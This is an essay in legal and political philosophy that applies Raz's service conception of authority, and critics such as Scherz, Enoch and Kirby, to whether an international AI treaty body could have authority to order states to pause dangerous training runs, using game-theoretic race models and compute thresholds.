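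The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009), in *Are Sovereigns Entitled to the Benefit of the International Rule of Law*, points out that states are the main makers and enforcers of international law, which makes them look more like officials than private citizens. Nobody thinks a tax office, for example, has a right to privacy against tax law. He argues that a state's sovereignty is a legal construct that exists for people's benefit, and that individuals are the ultimate subjects of international law.

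Besson's reply to Waldron, *Sovereignty, International Law and Democracy* (2011), combines this idea with Raz's theory, as her *The Authority of International Law* (2009) had. A rule that binds a state also burdens individuals, either because it costs public money or because the state must pass laws to carry it out. A pact's limit on computing power, for instance, would apply to an engineer through a national statute. Besson therefore calls states "proxy subjects", which can be bound only as representatives of their people.

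The philosopher Bernd Krehoff (2011), in *The Legitimacy of International Legal Institutions*, also looks beyond states. He defines the subjects of an international institution as those whose reasons it is meant to serve, and holds that they are located all over the world. He notes that Raz traced the reasons behind political authority to "ordinary individual morality", which suggests that Raz's theory was never about the interests of institutions.

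It can make sense to address orders to states even if individuals are the final subjects. Besson (2010), in *Theorizing the Sources of International Law*, observes that individuals and collective agents cannot always act on the same reasons, or act on them in the same ways. A parent has a reason to protect a child from a dangerous AI but cannot inspect a data center. The state can, so it can act on that reason where the parent can do little.

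Besson criticizes Waldron for being concerned only with individuals. On her view, sovereign equality protects a people as a group, and a state should decide some matters for itself even if an international body would decide them better. This is the independence condition applied to states. A country's official language might be such a matter.

Tasioulas's approach and Besson's would usually lead to the same verdict on a pact. If a government represents its people well, a body that helps the state follow its reasons also helps the people follow theirs. The verdicts are more likely to differ when a government represents its people badly.

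### The adviser and the loudspeakers

Some of a state's reasons may be the wrong kind to support authority, even if we know what they are. Scherz argues that self-regarding reasons cannot support it on their own. He starts from an example by the legal philosopher Leslie Green, in which Carol is an excellent investment adviser and David would certainly do best by following her advice. Green also supposes that David managing his own money has no intrinsic value. Carol seems to pass the normal justification test, yet Green denies that she has authority to act for David. Her skill shows only that David would be justified in giving her that authority.

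David might be investing for his family, in which case some of his reasons would concern other people. To exclude such reasons, Scherz imagines being stranded on a desert island, with no hope of rescue or contact, where loudspeakers issue commands. Whoever gives the commands knows the island and the castaway's goals very well. The castaway may follow the commands, but does no moral wrong by ignoring them. Scherz concludes that the loudspeakers have no authority, however good their guidance.

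This goes against Raz's theory as Hershovitz illustrated it with Eboo, the doctor who had authority over Andy's choice of medicine. If Scherz is right, Eboo would seem to be only an adviser until Andy agreed to treatment, unless Andy's illness endangered someone else.

Raz's defenders reply, with good reason, that the independence condition already covers such cases. Deciding for oneself may matter more than deciding well when the question is how to invest one's savings or how to spend one's days on an island. If so, neither Carol nor the loudspeakers meet all of Raz's conditions, so they never had authority under his theory.

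Scherz answers that the condition does not specify which matters people should decide for themselves. To apply it, we must already know whether the castaway should decide alone about life on the island, which is the question at issue. As Scherz notes, Raz accepted that the condition frames this problem without solving it.

That does not make the condition false. Any theory of authority has to say which choices belong to the individual, and Raz may be right that no formula can identify them. But Green's example is harder for the reply to handle than the island, because Green stipulates that there is no intrinsic value in David managing his own money. A defender of Raz could say that this stipulation removes what makes us side with David. That may be right, but it would still be strange to say that David violated a duty by buying the wrong bonds.

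Scherz's explanation is that, when nobody else is affected, a person's decisions determine what is right for them to do. Raz would reject this. If the island's spring is poisonous, drinking from it is a bad idea whatever the castaway decides, and the loudspeakers can warn of the danger. But a castaway who ignores the warning seems foolish rather than disobedient. Scherz could therefore be right that reasons concerning only the person themselves do not support authority, even if Scherz is wrong about where those reasons come from.

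The dispute matters less when an act endangers other people, because both theories then allow that someone might have authority over it. An argument for a pact's authority is therefore stronger if it does not depend on self-regarding reasons.

### What a catastrophe changes

The campaigners' case for an AI treaty relies heavily on a state's interest in its own survival, which looks as self-regarding as a reason can be. If Scherz's argument is sound, this interest could make it wise to join a pact or listen to its experts, but could not alone give a pact body the right to issue orders. This applies Scherz's argument to AI, which she does not discuss.

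But states have other reasons to prevent a catastrophe. On the institutional view, a state's survival matters because its citizens would otherwise die or lose its protection, and the state owes them that protection as a duty to others. On the collective view, a people might claim the right to gamble with its own existence, perhaps by voting to accept a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for great wealth. The citizens who voted against it would have a strong complaint, which is one reason to agree with Scherz that the collective view is not enough by itself.

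A people's claim to decide for itself does not extend to deciding for its neighbors. A country of 50 million has well under 1% of the world's population, so if its training run led to human extinction, more than 99% of the dead would be foreigners. If the catastrophe began in China, the figure would still be over 80%.

Counting those people can reverse the result of the prudential calculation. When the scientists in the earlier example put the risk at 0.1%, the expected loss the country could avoid by stopping was only 0.8 times its gain, so it had a self-interested reason to carry on. Suppose that losses are proportional to deaths, and that the country of 50 million gives each foreign life a tenth of the weight of a domestic one. The avoidable loss rises to about 13.5 times the gain, and the state should stop. This leaves out any benefits of the run to foreigners, but they would have to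 be very large to change the answer.

The calculation still uses the government's own estimate of the danger. A government that put the risk at one in a million would carry on even with foreign lives included, and it might be wrong. But because it has other-regarding reasons, it can no longer claim that the run concerns no one else.

The philosopher John Simmons made a similar claim on behalf of individuals. He argued that an efficient and charitable insurance company may be a good thing, but that does not oblige anyone to buy a policy from it, and the same is true of a just state. Simmons allowed an exception for cases where failing to act would affect one's duties to others. Scherz replies that people who live together constantly risk interfering with each other, so they cannot simply mind their own business. A government that hosts a potentially catastrophic training run is in the same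 position toward other countries.

An investment treaty is much closer to the insurance policy. Such treaties protect each country's investors in the other, and many let investors take the host government to arbitration. Scherz thinks it is up to the people whether to submit to the treaty, even if it would help their economy and the arbitrators would handle foreign investors better than the government's ministers do. A country that refuses may lose investment, as David may lose money by ignoring Carol, but it does not put anyone abroad in danger. A country that lets a dangerous run go ahead does put people abroad in danger, like a David who stores explosives in the cellar of an apartment block.

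Scherz distinguishes purposes that states may pursue, such as investment and trade, from purposes they have a duty to pursue, such as securing peace, addressing climate change and protecting human rights. State consent is less important for institutions that serve the required purposes. Preventing an AI catastrophe seems to be one of these duties, since it concerns both the lives of a state's citizens and the safety of other peoples. But some terms of a pact, such as those about who may buy AI chips, could be mainly commercial rather than part of that duty.

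A state might still lose a great deal by obeying. In *Functional and Existential Authorities*, Cyr (2015) discusses Raz's example of a military commander who should put the country's defense above the soldiers' interests. The commander can have authority over the soldiers because they too should put the country first, but Cyr complains that Raz never explains why they should. A pact body would need a similar explanation for why a state should give up the gains from a run. That explanation is easier to find, because the duty not to gamble with other people's lives is less controversial than a duty to risk one's own life for one's country.

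States can also have other-regarding reasons to develop AI. If a training run might produce a treatment for a disease that kills thousands of citizens every year, the government has a reason to continue it that has nothing to do with national pride or profit, and foreign patients might benefit too. The dependence thesis requires a pact body to take such reasons into account, so a body that considered only the danger would do its job badly.

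According to Scherz, the argument defeats most claims that sovereignty makes states immune to international authority, but a further argument is needed to show that a particular institution has authority over them. That further argument could start from the things states do badly alone, which Scherz says include judging their own cases. A government that assesses a training run by its own leading AI company comes close to judging its own case.

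### Rulers and the people they rule

Suppose the country in the example is a dictatorship, and its ruler wants the new model because it would make dissidents easier to find. That wish may explain why the government resists the pause order, but it is not one of the state's reasons. On the institutional view, the state has reason to do what serves the people it governs. A ruler's wish to stay in power doesn't give the state a reason to act, just as a hospital director's wish for a bigger office doesn't give the hospital a reason to build one. On the other two views, the ruler is only one citizen among many.

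A pact body that stopped the run would therefore not fail the state merely by making the ruler less secure, and it would not gain authority over the state by keeping the ruler in office. Miotti's warning that superintelligence could overpower every government's security forces might well persuade a dictator to sign a treaty out of fear for the regime, but that fear would not make the pact's orders legitimate.

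The fall of a government can matter in a different way if it would lead to civil war or leave nobody to run the hospitals. A pact body should then take it into account for the sake of the people who would suffer, as it would a famine or an earthquake.

Democratic governments also have interests that their states do not share, such as winning the next election. Hadjigeorgiou (2016), in *Legitimacy, Authority, Reasons, and International Norms*, points out that later governments and generations inherit international norms, so the reasons of the government in office cannot justify them. Officials should accept or reject a norm based on the reasons of the people they represent. Hadjigeorgiou therefore prefers Besson's extension of Raz to Tasioulas's, which he thinks leaves out the relationship between a state and its own subjects.

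According to Besson, when a government does not represent its people, an international directive does not bind them as legitimate law, and so it does not bind their state as legitimate law either. The state may still face legal sanctions, and it still has a moral duty to do whatever is right regardless of the directive.

For an AI pact, that remaining duty might not be enough. A dictatorship would still have to pause a training run that really was too dangerous, but the pact's order to pause would add no duty, and the government could go back to relying on its own scientists. China is a one-party state, so if Besson's condition requires democratic representation, a pact might lack authority over one of the two leading AI powers. Besson does not draw this conclusion, and she does not specify in her 2011 article exactly how representative a government has to be.

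Scherz reaches a different result after considering the opposite objection, that international institutions might have more authority over non-democratic states than over democracies because there is more for them to improve. A human rights court, for instance, could do more good in a country that tortures prisoners. Scherz thinks it would be a problem if only non-democracies were bound. Rules that exempt some states are less reliable for all of them, and countries of the global North created many international institutions and still have great influence there. Given the history of colonialism, letting those countries bind others while exempting themselves would be a form of domination.

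Scherz answers that the most basic reasons behind political authority are reasons to respect others as equally autonomous, and that these apply to every state. An institution may have authority over human rights and not over trade, but within its field it has authority over all its member states or none. This departs from Raz, whose pharmacologist could be free of a drug law that bound everyone else. Scherz defends the departure partly by saying that uneven authority would be unattractive. That is a good reason to want uniform authority, but it does not show that a pact body would guide every state better than the state would guide itself.

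Scherz also favors a general presumption that states, even undemocratic ones, represent their people. She recognizes the danger in this. If international law lets whoever controls a territory by force sell its natural resources, it helps to rob the people who live there. But refusing to deal with such a government as an equal can deprive its people of their only voice in international affairs.

The presumption is easier to accept for a pause order than for many other burdens. It would be troubling if a dictator's signature could commit a population to decades of debt payments, since the people had no say and the dictator may have kept the money. A pause order mainly stops the government and its companies from endangering people, most of whom live in other countries. The state has a duty not to endanger them, however its government came to power, and they are in no less danger when that government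 is a dictatorship.

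## Can coordination against catastrophe create authority?

A state acting alone on its duty not to endanger other peoples can stop its own dangerous training runs, but a rival may still build the dangerous system, even if the state's scientists judge every run correctly. Better advice would not help the state, because it needs the rival to stop too, and the rival may be waiting for it to stop first. Raz thought the ability to get many agents to act together was an important factor in the legitimacy of political authorities, and possibly the main one. If that also applies to states, a treaty body could have authority even over governments that know as much about AI as its inspectors do.

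### Taking charge at an accident

Raz gives the example of an accident scene. Saving lives there requires coordination, which requires someone to be in charge of the rescue. If someone present can do this, the others ought to let them.

Raz gives no details, so suppose five drivers stop at a crash where a van has trapped two people. Lifting the van takes four people, and a fifth must warn oncoming traffic. If each driver does whatever seems most useful, two may go to warn traffic, leaving too few to lift the van. Then one driver starts assigning jobs. She knows no more about first aid than the others, and giving the same jobs to different people would have worked just as well, but once the others follow her instructions, the group is able to lift the van.

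Each driver already had a reason to help the people under the van, and acts on it more successfully by doing the job the rescue's organizer gives them than by choosing one. Her authority therefore satisfies the normal justification thesis for as long as the emergency lasts. Raz uses the case mainly to make a point about the independence condition. Deciding for oneself is often valuable, but accepting someone's authority can also be a moral duty, and letting someone else assign jobs in a rescue doesn't make anyone's life less their own. He thinks politics has many less dramatic cases like this, in which people can best secure an important good for themselves and others by deferring to an authority that coordinates them.

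According to Raz, expertise may allow someone to predict events but does not itself change anything, whereas an authority that coordinates people gives them ways of reaching their goals that did not exist before. If it takes several drivers to lift a van, none of them has a reason to take hold of the bumper until the others are ready to lift. Likewise, a state might have little reason to suspend a valuable training run alone, but a strong reason to suspend it as part of a joint halt.

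### Does a coordinator need a right to rule?

One objection draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of convention. Suppose a phone call drops and both people want to resume it. If both ring back, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens. They don't care which of them rings, as long as the other waits. On Lewis's account, a convention that the original caller rings back can solve the problem and then sustain itself, because each person expects the other to follow it and wants to follow it if the other does. The convention only has to be salient, meaning it stands out from the alternatives.

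According to Raz, some writers have concluded that political authorities have no right to rule as such. They reason that the only or main function of these authorities is to coordinate people, which requires only the ability to make one outcome stand out. In the roadside case, a printed card from the van's glove compartment reading "four lift, one warns traffic" could have replaced the driver's instructions, and a card has no right to command anyone. An AI pact might likewise coordinate governments without having any right to command them. If two governments both wanted to stop at some level of computation and needed only to agree on a figure, a number in a summit communiqué would be enough.

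Raz replies that the coordination we need from political authorities is rarely of this kind. In his sense, coordinating people just means getting them to play their parts in a plan likely to bring about some result. They need not all be content with their parts. If a river is about to flood a town, the plan may be to open a sluice and ruin one farmer's crop, and no convention will make the farmer want to open it. An AI pact would also burden countries unevenly, since a country with most of the world's advanced chips would give up far more than one with hardly any.

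He also points out that people often disagree about whether they need to coordinate, and how. The two callers know the line went dead, and the drivers can see the van, but governments have no such shared view of AI. A salient number helps only governments that already want to agree on one, and Trump, for example, opposes regulating AI globally.

For Raz, coordination can create authority only if it serves goals that people ought to have. A Lewis convention serves whatever preferences people happen to have, including those of a price-fixing cartel. Two AI powers might agree to keep everyone else out of the market while both go on building dangerous systems. A body that ran this scheme efficiently would gain no authority from doing so, even if both governments were satisfied with it.

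These replies seem right about politics, and even more so about a pact, but they do not refute the objection in cases that resemble the phone call. Salience is not enough, but that does not show that a right to rule is what is missing, since force might also get the sluice open. Raz needs a case where the subjects would comply better with the reasons that apply to them by treating the coordinator's decisions as binding, and simple arithmetic shows where a pact might provide one.

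### Two states and a race

In a hypothetical case, two states can each restrain their AI development or race ahead. The numbers below, invented for illustration, show how good each outcome is for one state. The other state faces the same choice.

| What the state does | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Races | 3 | 1 |
| Races, with a bigger prize for racing alone | 5 | 1 |
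| Races, with the bigger prize, after subtracting harm to other peoples | 3 | −1 |

In the first two rows, mutual restraint is the state's best outcome, and showing restraint while the other state races is its worst. If *q* is now the probability that the other state shows restraint, then restraint is worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Restraint is better only if *q* is more than one half.

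Suppose that without a pact *q* is 0.4. Racing is worth 1.8 and restraint only 1.6, so the state should race, although it would much prefer that neither state raced. A pact with inspections raises *q* to 0.8, which makes restraint worth 3.2 and racing 2.6. The pact changes what the state has reason to do without changing any of the four outcomes or the state's view of them.

According to an entry on authority in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists expect political authorities to solve assurance problems, as well as coordination and free-rider problems. This case is an assurance problem because each state is willing to restrain itself if it can be confident that the other will. The objection based on Lewis is also strongest here, because anything that raised *q* to 0.8 would have had the same effect. A good set of spy satellites could have done so without giving either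 state a duty to obey.

But *q* also has to stay high. Suppose that each month each government has a 10% chance of receiving a false report that the other is cheating, and that either would start racing again if it received one. The chance that restraint survives a year is 0.9 to the power of 24, or about 8%. Each government can foresee this, so neither should have put *q* at 0.8. They would do better if both accepted a pact body's finding on whether a breach had occurred, and did not act on their own suspicions in the meantime, though a body that missed real breaches would be worse than none. Raz similarly says that when a political authority is otherwise legitimate and reasonably successful, people will typically be right, at least in some areas, to treat it as an authority on whether coordination exists at all. He does not discuss treaties there, but applied to a pact, his remark would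 mostly concern verification.

If the payoff for racing alone rises to 5, perhaps because the winner expects a lasting lead, racing is worth 1 + 4*q* and restraint is still worth 4*q*, so racing is better by 1 whatever the other state does. This is a free-rider problem of the kind game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance no longer helps, because a pact that raises *q* from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the value of restraint from 1.6 to 3.2 but also raises the value of racing from 2.6 to 4.2.

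Here a pact must change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty that lowers a racing state's payoff by more than 1 on average, or rely on the states facing the same choice every year. If a breach then ends cooperation for good, a state that races gains 1 in the first year and loses 3 in each later year, so restraint is the better choice as long as the chance of each further year is above a quarter. But a government that expects to win the race outright may think there will be no further years, in which case the later losses would not deter it.

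A pact body's authority over the state is doubtful in this version, if the payoffs represent all the state's reasons. Each state gets 4 if both obey the body and 1 if neither does. Raz says that the inhabitants of a country who have reason to improve their economic position have reason to do so through a common authority, where that works better than acting independently of one. This suggests comparing a world with the authority to a world without it. But his test also applies to each subject separately, and a state that could cheat without affecting anyone else's conduct would get 5. Penalties would make cheating unwise, but threatening the state would not give the body authority over it.

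The earlier payoffs left out other-regarding reasons. The last row subtracts 2 from each racing payoff to account for the danger that racing creates for other peoples. Restraint now beats racing by 4 to 3 if the other state restrains, and by 0 to −1 if it races, so the state should restrain whatever *q* is. The figure of 2 is arbitrary, but anything above 1 gives the same result.

This state therefore has a reason to restrain itself even without a pact. A pact would still bring the other state's restraint, which raises the value of the outcome from 0 to 4. It might also correct a mistake, because a government that counts only its own country's gains will believe that it is in the free-rider version and ought to race. The state might therefore conform to its reasons much better by following the body than by following its ministers' calculations, so a right to direct the state no longer looks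 unnecessary here.

A government might object that if its rival is going to race anyway, joining in makes the world safer because the rival is more reckless. Suppose this is true, and racing against a racing rival does a net harm to other peoples of only 0.5. If the rival races, racing is then worth 0.5 and restraint 0, but restraint is still better if the rival restrains. This is again an assurance problem, with a threshold for *q* of one third instead of one half. So the objection, even if sincere and correct, supports racing when there is no pact, but not refusing a pact that works.

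### How a vague duty becomes a number

A duty to restrain does not specify how large a training run may be or when a government should report one.

Raz discusses two ways in which the law can require something that people already have reason to do. The law forbids murder, but respect for human life is reason enough not to kill, and ideally people refrain for that reason and not because of the law. With taxes, the law turns a general reason into a definite duty. People have reason to pay their share of the cost of public services even without a tax law, but only the law gives them reason to pay exactly the sum on the tax bill and to pay it to a particular office. Ideally, Raz thinks, people pay both because the law requires it and because they owe a contribution.

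A pact could contain requirements of both kinds. A ban on knowingly building a system that would wipe out humanity would resemble the law against murder, because building such a system is wrong even without a treaty. A compute limit is closer to a tax. States have reason not to train catastrophically dangerous systems, but that reason doesn't favor the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP over one twice or half as high. If the pact body has authority, a government that had no duty to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP before the limit took effect has one afterward.

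States might each try to observe the vague duty in good faith and still fail. Suppose one government believes that the danger starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and its rival believes that it starts at 10²⁴. The first approves a run of 5 × 10²⁴ and considers itself restrained. The second detects the run, concludes that a race has begun, and starts a run of its own. A shared threshold, even a slightly wrong one, would have prevented this.

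A pact body may be able to serve a state's reasons by doing things that the state itself has no reason to do. A single government cannot enter another country's data centers, and it would achieve nothing by writing rules for the whole world's chips. Raz considers a similar case, taxes that pay for job training. An ordinary citizen has no reason to levy taxes but does have reason to want a better income, and that general reason can support more specific ones. Those who act on the citizen's behalf may be able to pursue the goal by means that the citizen lacks, and when they do, the citizen acquires new reasons, such as a reason to pay the tax. Similarly, if a pact body inspects everyone's data centers, a state acquires a reason to let the inspectors in.

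Any fixed number will be wrong in some cases. Quigley, a critic of Raz, observes that laws must be general to be usable, so even the best states will routinely give orders that are not the best for the case at hand. Quigley thinks Raz's exception for experts is too narrow, because people who are not experts can also recognize an official error.

Suppose a government wants to train a weather model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the treaty's limit. Everyone who has looked at the plans agrees that the model could only predict rain, so the government may well be right that the run is harmless. But the limit also helps states detect cheating from a distance, and other states cannot tell from a power bill what the model does. The government should therefore apply for an exemption and wait for the answer. If the treaty body had no exemption procedure, or rejected applications without reading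 them, that would count against its authority over such runs, because states would lose harmless and useful models for very little extra safety.

Also, only some figures could count as making the duty precise. A tax of 100% would not specify each person's fair share. A threshold just above the largest training run planned by one member's favorite company, and just below the largest planned by its competitor, would raise the suspicion that someone had chosen it for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

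### The passenger who takes charge

The driver at the crash gave the others reasons to act, and on Raz's view she had authority over the rescue, though not everyone will agree. In *סמכות ומתן-טעמים*, the Hebrew version of *Authority and Reason-Giving*, David Enoch (2014) describes an ordinary passenger who takes the initiative in an emergency and gives instructions to people less calm than she is. If she shouts "Everyone to the right!", people are likely to do it, and acting together is the best way to save lives, then everybody has a duty to move right. Enoch leaves open whether she has authority over them.

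In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch distinguishes three kinds of reason-giving. In "purely epistemic" reason-giving, someone points out a reason you already had, as when a colleague warns you that telling off a co-worker will sour the mood in the department. In "triggering" reason-giving, someone gives you a reason only by changing the facts. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives you a reason to buy less because you already had a reason to save money. "Robust" reason-giving seems to do something more. A friend who asks you to read a dull draft means the request itself to be your reason, and if you read the draft only because your boss was listening, the request did not work as she intended.

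For Enoch, authority is roughly the power to give people duties in the robust sense. Someone who claims authority intends to put another person under a duty, communicates this intention, and means the other person to act because they recognize it. The attempt succeeds only if there is an independent reason to do what the claimant directs. Enoch shows how it can fail with the example of a cruel dictator's son. If you ignore the boy's "orders", he will get upset, then his father will, and innocent people will die. You may have a duty to do as the boy says, and he may fully intend you to treat his word as binding, but he has no authority over you. He has merely triggered reasons that come entirely from the danger to innocent people.

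Enoch thinks that robust reason-giving is itself a special kind of triggering, so the two are harder to distinguish than they seem. He also admits that he has no general account of how the claimant's intention must figure in the other person's reasoning. Those who deny that the passenger has authority would say that, like the dictator's son, she only triggers reasons people already have. On this view, she changes what the crowd will probably do, and so changes what each person's existing duty to help save lives requires.

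A pact body could easily have the intentions that Enoch requires. Its officials would issue a pause order as binding and would intend governments to comply because the body had ordered it. But its authority depends on whether states have reason to do as the body directs, or only reason to do what the situation requires once the order has gone out. One way to tell is to ask whether states would still have the same reason to pause if the order were a fake.

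Suppose a faulty recording, rather than the passenger, had shouted "Everyone to the right!" and the crowd had started to move. You would have the same duty to move right, even if you knew about the fault. Now suppose hackers send every member of a pact a forged order to pause a class of training runs, and all of them comply. If one government discovers the forgery, it might wait a day or two until the others know, in case a sudden restart looks like cheating. After that it is free to resume, because nobody with access to the monitoring data had judged the runs dangerous. So it matters to the government whether a pause order really comes from the body, while it need not matter to you who shouted.

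The difference depends on what the order does. A pause order involves judgment about danger as well as coordination, and Raz argues in his reply to the objection based on Lewis that the two are inseparable in the normal work of political authorities. If the forged message had only set a common date for filing reports, and every government had already adjusted its calendar, it would have served nearly as well as a real one. When a pact body only synchronizes its members, it is hard to see how its position differs from the passenger's.

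Enoch suggests, however, that the passenger's claim to authority looks better once the others have got used to acting on what she says. He does not explain why, but a plausible reason is that the group will face more obstacles before it is safe. If people argue whenever they dislike an instruction, she will soon be unable to coordinate them, so each has a reason to follow her that does not depend on the merits of the present instruction. A permanent pact body would have the same advantage over a single summit, and would have it for years.

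Enoch also loosens Raz's account of what following an authority involves. He thinks a reason not to dwell on certain considerations may be enough, instead of an exclusionary reason. Someone who counts calories may have good reason not to think about them while ordering dessert with friends, because it would spoil everyone's evening, even though the calories still matter. Under this version, governments could still argue against a compute limit at every annual meeting, just as Raz allows citizens to question a law's wisdom and campaign for its reform. They would only have to avoid reconsidering, before each training run, whether the limit applied to them.

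### A coordinator needs followers

If everybody had ignored the driver at the crash, she would have had no authority over them. Raz argues that much of what political authorities are for, such as public services and personal security, requires them to coordinate large numbers of people. They can only do that if a considerable part of the population follows them or at least conforms to their directives, so on these matters only a de facto authority can be a legitimate one. Raz contrasts this with a reclusive scholar who knows more than anyone about eighteenth-century farming, and who is an authority on the subject even if unknown and unpublished.

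Raz adds that governments as they are in our world need more than to be followed. They must also have a right to use force against people who flout some of their directives, and must use it effectively. This may not hold for a pact body, which could leave enforcement to its members. But the free-rider version of the example suggests that somebody would have to penalize cheating.

This creates a problem of sequence for a new pact. The body cannot coordinate states until they follow it, so it cannot yet derive authority from coordinating them. But without that authority, states lack one of the reasons to follow it. In the first version of the two-state example, a government that thinks there is a 40% chance its rival will observe a new pact still has reason to race, however well the pact is drafted.

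The first states to comply can have reasons other than coordination, so there is no vicious circle. They may comply because they promised to, want access to chips, or fear sanctions. If enough of them do, *q* rises past the threshold, and coordination then gives states a reason to comply. Treaties also commonly enter into force only after a certain number of states have ratified, so the early ones don't have to exercise restraint alone. A pact body's claim to a right to rule might be false on its first day and become true because enough governments acted as though it already was.

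The number of governments observing a pact would be a poor measure of whether it was widely followed. A limit on training runs would coordinate nothing if 150 states observed it but none had the chips to exceed it. As long as the United States and China lead in AI, a pact that either of them ignored would probably fail to coordinate states, but one that only those two observed might succeed for a while.

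This also raises some difficulty for Raz's replies to the objection based on Lewis. He was right that governments may disagree about whether they need to coordinate, and may not have the goals they ought to have. A body that could get such governments to coordinate would be especially valuable. But they are also the least likely to follow it, and it has no authority of this kind until they do, even if the world badly needs it.

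If most AI powers ignored a pact, its members would still have a duty not to endanger other peoples, and they might still learn something from its inspectors. But if the leading powers were training models with far more compute than the pact's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a small country that stopped at exactly that limit would reassure nobody, and its government would have no more reason to choose that figure than any other cautious one.

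## Can governments know that a pact would guide them better?

Suppose the leading AI powers comply with a pact, and its technical body judges training runs better than national scientists do. A government that receives a pause order cannot see either fact directly. It has an order from a body that may be only a few years old, some monitoring results, and its own scientists' opinion that the body is wrong. On Raz's theory, the body's authority over the government depends partly on whether the government could find out that the body is worth obeying.

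### Why an authority must be recognizable

Raz bases this knowability condition on the purpose of authority, which is to help people conform better to their reasons. People can reliably use an authority for this only if they can tell who has authority and what the directives are. Someone who cannot form trustworthy beliefs about this might still obey the right body, but only by luck. Raz concludes that where reasonable inquiry would not reveal a body's justification, people are under no authority on the matter.

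Raz means this literally, and isn't just saying that people would have a good excuse for disobeying. If obeying Jane would help you follow your reasons better, but you could learn this only through an inquiry that would be irrational to carry out, then he says you have no reason to obey her and she has no authority over you. He compares this with getting five pounds from someone by offering them ten in return. It would work, but you have no reason at all to do it, rather than a reason that is outweighed by the cost.

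How much inquiry is reasonable depends on how much the authority might improve people's conformity with their reasons, and on how important the matter is. Raz gives no figures, but suppose a catastrophe would cost a country $10 trillion, and following the body a pact sets up might make one less likely by a tenth of a percentage point. The improvement would be worth about $10 billion, so a government could reasonably spend $50 million and a year of its scientists' time on finding out whether the body was reliable. It would be unreasonable to spend as much on deciding who should design the reporting forms, because that matters far less.

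High stakes therefore make it harder for a government to plead ignorance, because they make a longer inquiry reasonable, and a longer inquiry can uncover more facts. If a ministry skimmed the body's first annual report and found it unconvincing, that would not show that the body lacked authority.

The government would have to do most of this work in advance, since it cannot spend a year studying an institution that has just ordered an immediate pause. It can do so because the inquiry concerns the body's general reliability, not the merits of each order. Smaller members could also rely on others' studies. Raz accepts that most of our justified beliefs rest partly on testimony.

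### Does the government have to believe it?

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, asks whether Raz requires subjects to believe that an authority is legitimate or only to be able to find out whether it is. Raz writes that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", which suggests the weaker requirement, but in the surrounding passage he says that people can reliably conform only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority. Raz also says that followers of an authority remain self-reliant because their own judgment leads them to recognize it, but Kirby points out that this is true only of people who do recognize it.

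Elsewhere Raz seems to reject any such requirement. He thinks a constitution based on sound principles can be legitimate even though some of its subjects mistakenly dispute it. Nazis and religious extremists will never accept a decent government's authority, and Raz says, "They are the people we need a government to control."

The obvious way to reconcile these texts is to require only that subjects could come to know. Kirby objects that long inquiry has entrenched disagreement about abortion and animal rights, for example. Adding that people could come to know the truth "in principle" doesn't help. Suppose that Robert Nozick's libertarian political theory were true and that John Rawls, who held a very different one, had studied it at length and remained unconvinced. Saying that Rawls could have known in principle seems to mean only that he could have known if he had been somebody else. Kirby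 notes that his dog could also have known in that sense.

This objection is weaker against governments than against people. A state can replace its ministers and scientific advisers and remain the same state, so one minister's fixed convictions do not limit what it could find out. Kirby's examples are also mostly moral and religious disputes, whereas much of the dispute about a pause order concerns what a model can do. If the duty required actual belief, a government could escape it by refusing to look at the evidence, which would be strange when the danger falls largely on other countries. The weaker requirement therefore seems better for a pact, although it gives up part of what Raz says about self-reliance, because a government that wrongly rejected the body would be bound against its own judgment.

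Kirby also finds a passage that suggests a different solution, in which a government may coerce people who do not accept its authority even if it has no authority over them. On that reading, a pact's members might be justified in forcing a skeptical state to stop a dangerous run, but the state would not be disobeying anyone if it continued.

### Could authority be hidden?

Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, argues that legitimacy does not have to be knowable. He says that extreme injustice makes a government illegitimate, and that ordinary people sometimes cannot see it. For example, many people in past societies built on slavery or colonial exploitation were in no position to know that their society was unjust.

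Brinkmann's argument does not directly refute Raz. It targets the idea that people can always find out whether a government is legitimate, including when it is not. Raz requires only that people can discover authority where it exists, so an illegitimate body could fool everyone without violating his condition. But the argument still poses a problem for him, because if a corrupt inspectorate would look just like an honest one from outside, a government's belief that an inspectorate is honest is not very reliable, even when it is true.

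Brinkmann's case of Anthony, a conscript, is closer to a pause order. Anthony's country is fighting a just war, but only a few politicians and diplomats know the reasons that make it just, and Anthony can find no evidence for them however hard he looks. Brinkmann finds it troubling to force him to fight, but thinks someone can be under an authority without being able to know it. A pact body might similarly order a pause because of something its inspectors saw in another country's laboratory, but be unable to say what they saw without revealing trade secrets or instructions for a weapon.

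A Razian can keep the condition even when the evidence is secret. A government must be able to know that the body judges such matters well, but it could know that without seeing the evidence behind a particular order. Anthony's position would be different if his country had opened its files on earlier wars after thirty years and historians had found that its secret reasons were usually good.

### Placani's doubts

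Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means acting on the assumption that it is true. In an example she takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone believes that a very tall ladder is stable but won't act on that belief until they have checked it. Placani argues that the normal justification thesis supports only acceptance. The thesis shows that a subject would do better by treating a body as a legitimate authority, which is a reason to act as if it were one but not evidence that it is.

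This seems to be the weakest of Placani's objections. For Raz, a body has authority if the conditions are met and nothing else counts against it, so evidence that they are met is evidence of authority. Its legitimacy is not a further fact behind the conditions, unlike the ladder's stability, which is separate from our willingness to climb. Placani is right that Raz does not think the conditions are always sufficient, but that only gives a subject more to check.

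Her objection about the independence condition is harder to answer. Sometimes there may be no common scale for comparing acting rightly with deciding for oneself, so a subject cannot know whether the condition is met. Raz concedes that it is then undetermined whether the person is subject to authority. A pact could face this problem if it overrode a country's traditions of open research for a small gain in safety. The problem is much less likely to arise when a pact restricts a training run that might kill millions of foreigners.

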